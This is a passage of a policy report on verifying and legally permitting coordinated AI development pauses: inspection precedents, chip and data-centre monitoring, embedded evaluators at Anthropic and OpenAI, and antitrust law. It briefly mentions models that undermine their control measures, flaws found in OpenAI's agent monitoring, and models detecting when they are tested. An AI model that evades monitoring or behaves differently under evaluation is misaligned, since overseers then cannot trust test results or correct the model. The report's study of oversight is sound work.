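By the same test, A and B need an auditor that catches at least 55% of cheats. But suppose the auditor shares its findings with B, and B learns enough about A's methods to get 3.2 instead of 2 by racing afterwards. That is more than the 2.9 B expects from keeping its promise, so B ends the pause. A can foresee this, so it refuses the inspection even if it never intended to cheat.

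Iraq's refusals to admit inspectors before the 2003 war fit this account. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his security service's offices. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

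Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. An AI developer might similarly worry that an inspection would reveal it is further behind than its investors believe.

Coe and Vaynman show that officials worried about this trade-off in very different periods, but it is harder to show that the worry prevented the deals, because a government that doesn't want an agreement can use secrecy as an excuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the problem of proving compliance without helping spies matters.

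### Do commercial secrets matter as much?

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky where civilian companies own the sites and have no military role. But negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention suggest that companies' secrets can also be an obstacle.

By July 2001, after more than six years of talks, negotiators had a 210-page draft, which the United States then rejected. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk", according to CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*. He also argued that it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance", according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). On this view, the draft failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, since visits would reveal the secrets of innocent companies and still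 not catch states that were cheating.

The objection is plausible for biology, where a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. But Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have deadlocked even without the American rejection, because some states had wanted to weaken the convention all along. Commercial secrets also have not prevented inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. International inspectors visit private chemical plants, and the owners may shield unrelated equipment from view.

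It could be harder to inspect AI developers than chemical companies without exposing trade secrets. A chemical company can keep a new process out of sight while inspectors look for nerve gas next door. But an AI developer's most valuable secrets include how it trains its models, and an inspector may have to look at the training to check that the developer is keeping its promise. A rival that learned those methods could use them within weeks, and private ownership of the laboratories would then offer little protection.

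Coe and Vaynman think an independent inspector could avoid the trade-off completely by reporting only whether each side had kept its promise, if both sides trusted the inspector to report cheating and keep everything else secret. After what happened in Iraq, a Chinese developer might doubt that an inspector with American staff could keep the other information secret.

### Restraint without inspectors

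Some limits have lasted for years with little or no inspection. The naval treaties of the 1920s and early 1930s had no inspectors, but the main powers mostly kept to their limits on large warships until the mid-1930s. A battleship took years to build and was nearly impossible to hide. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought a large one would soon be discovered.

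These navies could at least detect serious cheating from outside. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 are a better example of unverified restraint. There was little to gain from cheating on them, because both governments still had thousands of larger weapons. The United States also kept its ban on its own biological weapons after Pasechnik exposed the Soviet programme, so the ban evidently didn't depend on Soviet compliance.

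How much checking a pledge needs also depends on how strict it is. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when the rival hiding them already has 100.

AI companies could likewise choose promises that aren't worth breaking. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to use a new model for their own research for 14 days. A company that cheated would gain at most two weeks of faster research. If this limit reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to 3.2, a 25% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, and a few employees willing to report a breach might provide that chance. A company that cheated on every new model would gain more, but it would also be more likely to be reported.

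## What can rival AI developers and states verify about each other today?

Anyone can see when a rival releases a new model, so a promise not to release one is easy to check. Most other promises are harder to check because the evidence is in the company's data centres and computer records, or known only to its staff. Outside evaluators now see some of this evidence at Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company gave them access in order to monitor a slowdown.

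### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a company or state uses thousands of AI chips over several months. It calls these methods layers because each should give some assurance even if another fails.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | Needs research, and some chips may need replacing |
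| Network taps | A device that both sides have examined reads the data passing between chips | Might fit existing chips, but needs research |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to show how much work the chips did | Might fit existing chips, but needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches through a protected channel | Ready, but nobody knows how well it would work |
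| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Simple and familiar, with the same doubt |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted messages | In use already, but outsiders can't easily confirm the findings |

The taps and sensors can help check a company's account of how it used its chips. Suppose a company declares that it used a data centre throughout March to answer customers' questions. A tap could show whether the data moving between the chips fitted that description, and a power meter could show whether the chips did more work than the company declared.

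This equipment doesn't help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Satellites might find one, since a large data centre needs a big building, cooling equipment and a lot of power. But Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because locating a data centre is much easier than telling what its chips are doing.

Staff may know whether their company is keeping its pledge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report offences 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Companies that made a voluntary pledge would have to fund such rewards themselves, because no regulator would be collecting fines. They would also have to promise not to use secrecy agreements against anyone who reported a breach.

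### What the embedded evaluators can see

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI companies were under much less outside scrutiny at the start of 2026. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators often got little time, little information and limited access to the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was based on an exercise that any company could leave partway through for any reason.

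Anthropic promised in September to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had started to receive it by mid-October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

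Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic, but OpenAI has so far granted something narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own project:

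- Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests of its models' behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).
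- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it discovers.

OpenAI gives the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likes the choice of assessors but argues that this falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

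Rivals mostly learn what the evaluators publish, which can be much less than the company learns. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, tested how well OpenAI monitors its AI agents and found several flaws. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Apollo's terms are better in this respect because it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

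AI companies worry that evaluators will leak their secrets to competitors. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has more chances than most evaluators to do this accidentally. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive.

But an evaluator with staff in both companies is also the obvious candidate to check a pledge between them and report only whether each kept its promise. The companies would first have to change the evaluator's job, which is now to assess risks, and would probably have to choose the evaluator jointly.

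### No training run above a given size

An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit in the imagined pledge between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, would take 20,000 H100s almost five months. The chips would need roughly 30 megawatts of electricity. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed, but the run would still be a large industrial operation that many employees knew about.

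An auditor could estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. The other common method uses the model's size and the amount of training data. METR may not be able to use this method at Anthropic because it can't see the model's architecture.

The auditor also has to rule out runs that the company didn't declare. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and its records account for 95% of their time during a six-month pause. In the missing 5%, the chips could have done about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the auditor can rule out a completed run above the limit. If the company has a million H100s, the missing 5% could reach the limit in about two months. The records therefore have to account for a larger share of chip time as companies buy more chips.

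An evaluator who could read a developer's chip schedule might notice a forbidden training run within days. Without an evaluator, competitors might find out only when the finished model appeared months later, unless an employee talked. A cloud company knows how many chips it has rented to a developer, but it may not know what the developer is using them for, and it normally must keep its customers' business private.

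A state is harder to check than a company because it can build data centres in secret. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments limit the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, which acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

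Inspectors could look for secret sites if states allowed it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. A similar rule for data centres might deter cheating, but governments could be just as reluctant to use it.

### Why better algorithms are harder to check

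Developers also make progress by finding better ways to train models, which can take very little equipment. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total.

That is a hundred-thousandth of the limit in the imagined pledge. A single machine with eight H100s could do it in about four days, drawing about as much power as a few electric ovens. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such machine. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their scheme, partly because monitoring it would intrude on ordinary computer users.

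A limit on large runs still slows research somewhat. Many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint in large models, so developers need big runs to find out which are worth using. Some of the most important improvements also help much more at large scale than at small. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of computing power slows their research, and people who have studied the question disagree.

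If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, then after 16 months under a fixed limit, a developer could get from a permitted run what once took a run four times as large. Two companies could both fully keep a pledge on large runs while still racing in everything else.

The limit would have to fall over time to prevent this. But a lower limit covers more runs, including some unrelated to the frontier, and means the auditor can tolerate only smaller gaps in the accounts.

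### No release

If a company openly sells a model it has promised to hold back, its rivals will notice, usually on the same day. They can buy access and test the model themselves, so they don't need an inspector or the company's permission. The same check works between the United States and China, at least for products that each side can reach from abroad.

Some kinds of use aren't visible to the public. For example, a developer may supply the model only to a government or a few customers, or use it only inside the company. Evaluators and staff could report such use, but customers who had signed secrecy agreements might say nothing for months.

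The companies would also have to agree on what counts as a release. If Anthropic improves an existing model and keeps its name, OpenAI may consider that a new release. Outsiders could run the same tests on the product every month and ask questions if the scores jumped. Scher thinks such tests can prompt an investigation but can't settle it. Researchers are still poor at predicting how much a change will improve a model, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

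### No use of AI to automate AI research

A promise not to automate AI research would have to distinguish a researcher using an AI assistant from an AI system doing the work under a researcher's supervision.

Most of the evidence is in the company's own computer systems, which can record what people and AI agents ask the models to do, and who or what changed each piece of code. For companies that accept inspection, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system would read the code and the requests and report only suspected breaches, so that human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. The inspectors would still need to know that the system had been given everything it was supposed to check and had assessed it competently.

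METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic wrote about the risks of automated research in its February risk report. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. But METR was assessing an argument about danger, which is easier than establishing that nobody had used a model in a forbidden way.

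The reviews were also slow by the standards of a race. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, and its review of the corresponding section of the August report on 5 November. The 14 days in Anthropic's rule would have passed long before such a review came out. To check that rule in time, an evaluator would have to be in the building and able to see who was using the new model.

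The 14-day rule is otherwise fairly easy to verify, because it concerns one model for a short period. An evaluator could check which employees and systems had access to the model and what they used it for, and might find a breach within a day or two. But the rule doesn't cover research with older models.

A complete ban would be far harder to check, and may get harder still as AI systems take over research. By Scher's rough estimate, tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research. A secret project would need to recruit some of them, and any recruit might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, the project would need only chips and a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, largely for this reason. Monitoring AI systems does, however, raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

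### A minimum share of effort on safety

An auditor can count money, staff and computing power, but sampling records to check what share goes to safety may reveal only large shortfalls. Suppose a company promises 10% of its computing power. The auditor picks 200 jobs at random from the company's records and decides which ones are safety work. If the jobs are about equally large and the company is honest, the auditor should find about 20, though anything from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising. This would expose a company that used only 3%, but probably not one that used 8%.

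A larger sample would solve that problem, but companies could still relabel other work as safety. The parties could agree on a list of projects in advance, though it would soon be out of date.

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered that computing power, according to people familiar with the work. Baker and colleagues cite the article as evidence that leading companies have fallen short of promises to invest in safety. The public learned of the problem after ten months, and only because people talked to a journalist. An auditor with access to the accounts could have raised it after the first quarter.

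### How much has to wait for new tools?

Researchers disagree about how much rivals can verify today. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors using fairly simple methods could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. They would work on site, question employees and examine the equipment. Baker and colleagues agree that methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect that states could get round hardware-based methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

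The two sources partly address different cases. AI Frontiers describes inspectors at laboratories and data centres that have let them in, while Baker and colleagues want a system that works against a state determined to hide what it is doing. The first case is more relevant to a pledge between American companies.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still finds workable ways to verify several kinds of international agreement. But it also finds that detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, would face severe political difficulties.

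The most recent study of the US-China case is less definite. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort verification methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, or roughly inspectors, mathematical evidence and hardware. They write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

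Dong is more optimistic about mathematical evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written for Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already be used to prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's data or its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This would help verify a promise to test a model before release. It is less useful for a promise to pause, because the other side wants to know that something did not happen. A company could prove that one group of chips had spent the month serving customers, but a rival still wouldn't know whether the company was training a model on other chips it hadn't disclosed.

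Cost estimates are harder to find than opinions about readiness. Inspectors look cheap compared with the AI industry's revenue. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for all its work, less than half a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. New hardware could cost far more, especially if owners had to replace insecure chips. Harack and colleagues think near-term research and changes in government policy could reduce both the cost and the security worries.

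### Which promises could be conditional now?

Companies could pledge today to delay releases if their rivals do the same, and Chinese developers could take part. If one developer broke the pledge by releasing a model publicly, the others would see it almost at once and could respond by releasing their own. The pledge would not slow the development of new models much, but it would give society more time to prepare for each one.

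Anthropic and OpenAI could also agree on the 14-day rule, which needs only modest checking, provided OpenAI gave an evaluator the necessary access.

A limit on large training runs is feasible among American companies if each lets a shared auditor read its records of chip use. An auditor hired under the White House Accord to examine safety controls may have no right to see these records or to tell a competitor what is in them, but the companies could grant both rights by contract. This would not require new chips or sensors, because the main risk is an undeclared run in a known data centre, and a company would struggle to hide one from both its auditor and its own staff.

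The United States and China would rely mostly on intelligence agencies to verify the same limit. That might be enough for a short pause if neither government thought a few months of cheating would be decisive. A government that expects the first superintelligence to determine who wins would want chip tracking and tested monitoring equipment before agreeing.

A general ban on automated research is out of reach for now, even among American companies, because they would first have to agree on what it forbids. A pledge to spend a certain share of effort on safety is suitable for each company to make on its own, with an auditor reporting on it. A rival would be unwise to slow down in return for such a pledge, because the reported share depends so much on how the company classifies its work.

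Anthropic and OpenAI could test a shared auditor before either promises to slow down. They might ask METR to account for one month of chip use at one of each company's data centres, and to tell each company only whether the other's records added up. Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary pilots, and want experts to try to defeat the proposed methods before anyone relies on them.

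## May competing companies lawfully promise to slow down together?

In the United States, any company may slow down on its own, but rivals that sign a contract to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. A public "I will if others will" statement falls between these two cases. Members of Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would make some joint slowdowns lawful, but it did not appear to have passed by early December.

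### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which means they look at the agreement's effect on the market. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by letting them create a product that they couldn't make separately. The plaintiff can then reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

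Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", meaning without weighing their effects. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, the price of bread will probably rise, and a judge won't ask whether they had a good reason. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for individuals, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

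A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors agree to develop and release less than they otherwise would. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could therefore rule it illegal outright. Two Supreme Court cases show how hard it would be to avoid such a ruling.

The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright, but it applied the rule of reason because sports teams have to agree on some things before they can play each other. The NCAA still lost. AI developers would struggle to claim the same exception, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

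In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was unsafe. The argument for a joint pause rests on much the same claim, that competition makes developers careless.

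Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with the companies. Developers could also argue that a model nobody has trained yet doesn't count as output. But in 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on whether the agreement was illegal. Still, the government evidently thought that slowing research together could be.

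The companies might eventually win in court. But if customers proved that a pause had cost them $1 billion, the signers would owe $3 billion, and the customers could collect all of it from any one signer. It would be hard to prove what an unbuilt model was worth, but a company's lawyers may still want to avoid years of litigation.

### The better the pledge, the better the evidence

Felstead applies the law to the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Voluntary pausing carries little legal risk because the developers haven't agreed to anything, while a contract between them carries the most. A mutual auditor is easier to defend if each developer signs a separate contract with it, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

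He points out that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that help a pause succeed also prove there was an agreement. Prosecutors often have to infer a price-fixing cartel from phone records and hotel bills, but AI developers that followed the advice in the earlier sections would have a signed document with dates, an auditor and a list of fines.

### Is a public offer an invitation to collude?

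A company may watch its rivals and copy them, as long as it makes its own decision. If OpenAI had read about Anthropic's six-week delay and chosen to delay its own next model, that would normally have been lawful. This gives unconditional first steps a legal advantage over conditional offers, which may be one reason Anthropic has preferred unconditional steps.

Lawyers have written more about independent restraint and about contracts than about conditional offers, which fall between the two. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq says that each company can pace its own models, while a coordinated slowdown "may raise greater concerns". The law firm Holland & Knight similarly contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A company that says "I will if you will" is asking for something very like an agreement,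 though it has not reached one.

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each letter named all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court had no direct proof that the distributors had discussed the plan with each other, but it held that they had joined a conspiracy by knowingly going along with it. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered Anthropic's offer with matching pledges and all three then stopped training, a plaintiff could argue that they had made an agreement in public.

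A company can also face an antitrust case over an offer that nobody accepts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can challenge an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which published advertising inserts for newspapers, told investment analysts that the company would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival didn't pursue Valassis's customers. The FTC brought a case over this public statement, and Valassis settled in 2006.

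Anthropic's June 2026 offer is much safer than that. It mentions no prices, names no rival, and is part of a public policy debate. The hypothetical pledge discussed earlier, which names OpenAI and Google DeepMind and gives them a deadline to sign, would be riskier. Naming rivals and setting a deadline would thus make a conditional pledge more believable but also more legally dangerous.

The researchers' walkout described earlier would probably be safer, because antitrust law generally exempts employees who stop work together.

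### The argument over an exemption

When Amodei called for industry-wide limits in September 2026, he suggested in a footnote that they might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". AI companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

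On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies might want to keep new competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted their sincerity. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request "a ruse".

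Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law left room for safety work, and said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Two officials from the previous administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's job, said companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work.

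Kanter is probably right that companies may lawfully share information on security flaws. But the companies also want to agree on how fast to develop AI, and he didn't say that this was lawful. He assumes that a company can make its products safe without slowing down alongside its rivals, which the companies deny.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One warned that some industries had used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another objected that the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision might rule out weighing safety against competition. If so, agency guidance could not solve the problem, because the agencies can't overrule the Court.

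### The bill in Congress

In June, Representative Bob Latta offered an amendment to the annual defence bill that would let companies share information to coordinate delays in training or releasing AI (Latta, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Companies would first have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC in writing, describing the specific risk and the proposed limit.

The listed risks include AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer monitor or shut down. Self-improving AI counts if it creates a reasonable risk of one of these. A pause after a failed safety test would therefore fit this list better than a general slowdown to give society time to adapt.

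The companies would need no permission, but their protection would be fairly weak. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for the permitted purpose. The exemption would also not cover them if the Attorney General or the FTC decided that they were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. A developer might hesitate to stop a billion-dollar project on those terms, especially while the head of the FTC suspects it of trying to keep competitors out.

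Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a similar bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on 23 July, alongside a House version. The Senate text would expressly let companies "enter into agreements" to delay or limit development, whereas Latta's amendment covered only exchanges of information and assistance. This matters for a conditional pledge because permission to discuss a pause helps companies little if they may not agree to one.

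The bill's sponsors don't emphasise delays. Senator Schiff's office (2026) mentions delays in deploying high-risk models, but *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) doesn't. It presents the bill as protection against Chinese espionage and quotes Banks saying that America can't afford to lose the AI race. Google supports the bill. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division until early 2026, also supports it, so not every former enforcer opposes an exemption.

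Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. In December, it was unclear whether any version would survive.

### Other ways through

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. In 2020, for example, the department said it did not intend to challenge a plan by drug companies to share information about factories for Covid-19 treatments. That plan was meant to increase production, so it may be a poor guide to how the department would treat an agreement among AI developers to slow down.

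General guidance would help more companies at once. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in early 2026, as the Justice Department announced. They were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no guidance on AI slowdowns seems to have appeared since. Woodward suggested a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks as a possible model, but it covers technical warnings, not decisions about when to release a product. Customers and state governments could still sue despite a letter or guidance, although a court might find the agencies' view persuasive.

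The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and lets companies that register a project avoid triple damages. It would suit a shared safety laboratory, but it excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project, as a pause would.

The government could also bring the companies together, following the model of a health law that PolicyRisk summarises. Under that law, the health secretary chairs meetings of companies that develop medicines for emergencies, and officials keep a full transcript. If the companies reach an agreement, they are protected only once the Attorney General approves it, normally within 15 working days. This is stricter than Latta's notice rule, but a company would know whether it was protected before it stopped work.

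An invitation from the White House would not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity, because they had not obtained approval in the way Congress required. The companies that signed the White House Accord therefore could not rely on it to defend a joint pause.

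Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at a certain level of capability, obeying would not be a conspiracy. Rivals may also lobby together for such a law, even one that would reduce competition.

But a safety law could stop one dangerous model without slowing the rest of the industry. A draft that Anthropic gave to Congress would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposed in November would instead apply to everyone.

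Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised bill that would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. But President Trump remains in office, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

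| Route | Could it protect a joint slowdown? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Partly; others could still sue | Available |
| New guidance | Partly; others could still sue | The agencies are considering it |
| Research joint-venture statute | No, only joint research | In force |
| Exemption bill | Yes, for listed risks | Introduced in July |
| Government convener | Yes, if Congress creates one for AI | A model exists in health law |
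| Legal duty to slow down | Yes, because no agreement is needed | Proposals only |

### The European Union

American developers that sell in Europe must also follow EU competition law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

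But Article 101 allows agreements that benefit consumers enough, restrict competition no more than necessary and don't eliminate it. In 1999 the Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. AI developers could cite this case in support of a promise to withhold unsafe models, though a pause in all frontier research would be harder to defend.

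A public offer is usually lawful in Europe too, but the Commission warns in its guidelines that competitors who answer each other's announcements may be reaching an understanding.

### Can anyone punish a broken pledge?

A company might also face legal trouble for failing to slow down after promising to. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, meaning statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A customer who chose Claude because of Anthropic's safety promises might count as misled if Anthropic broke them, though the FTC would need evidence that such promises affect what people buy.

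A promise doesn't become deceptive just because the company later changes its mind. The FTC would have a better case if the company had never meant to keep the promise, or had secretly broken it while telling customers that it still applied. Anthropic would risk such a case if it used a new model on day 10 for research that its 14-day rule forbids, while still advertising the rule. In February 2026 it openly dropped its promise to pause, which carried much less risk.

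Conditional pledges are harder to enforce than unconditional ones because the FTC would first have to show that the rivals had met the condition. The hedged wording of Anthropic's June offer would make enforcement even harder.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

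California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company could write its conditional pledge into that framework, but it could later revise the framework if it published its reasons. A $1 million fine would also do little to deter a company with Anthropic's cash reserves.

Investors could sue if a company had lied to them and its shares fell when the truth came out. But if secret training produced a better model, the shares might rise.

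A rival that relied on the promise and slowed down would have the clearest grievance. It could sue for its losses if the promise was definite enough, but courts generally won't enforce an agreement that breaks antitrust law. Its account of accepting the offer and slowing down in return might also give its own customers the evidence they need to sue it.
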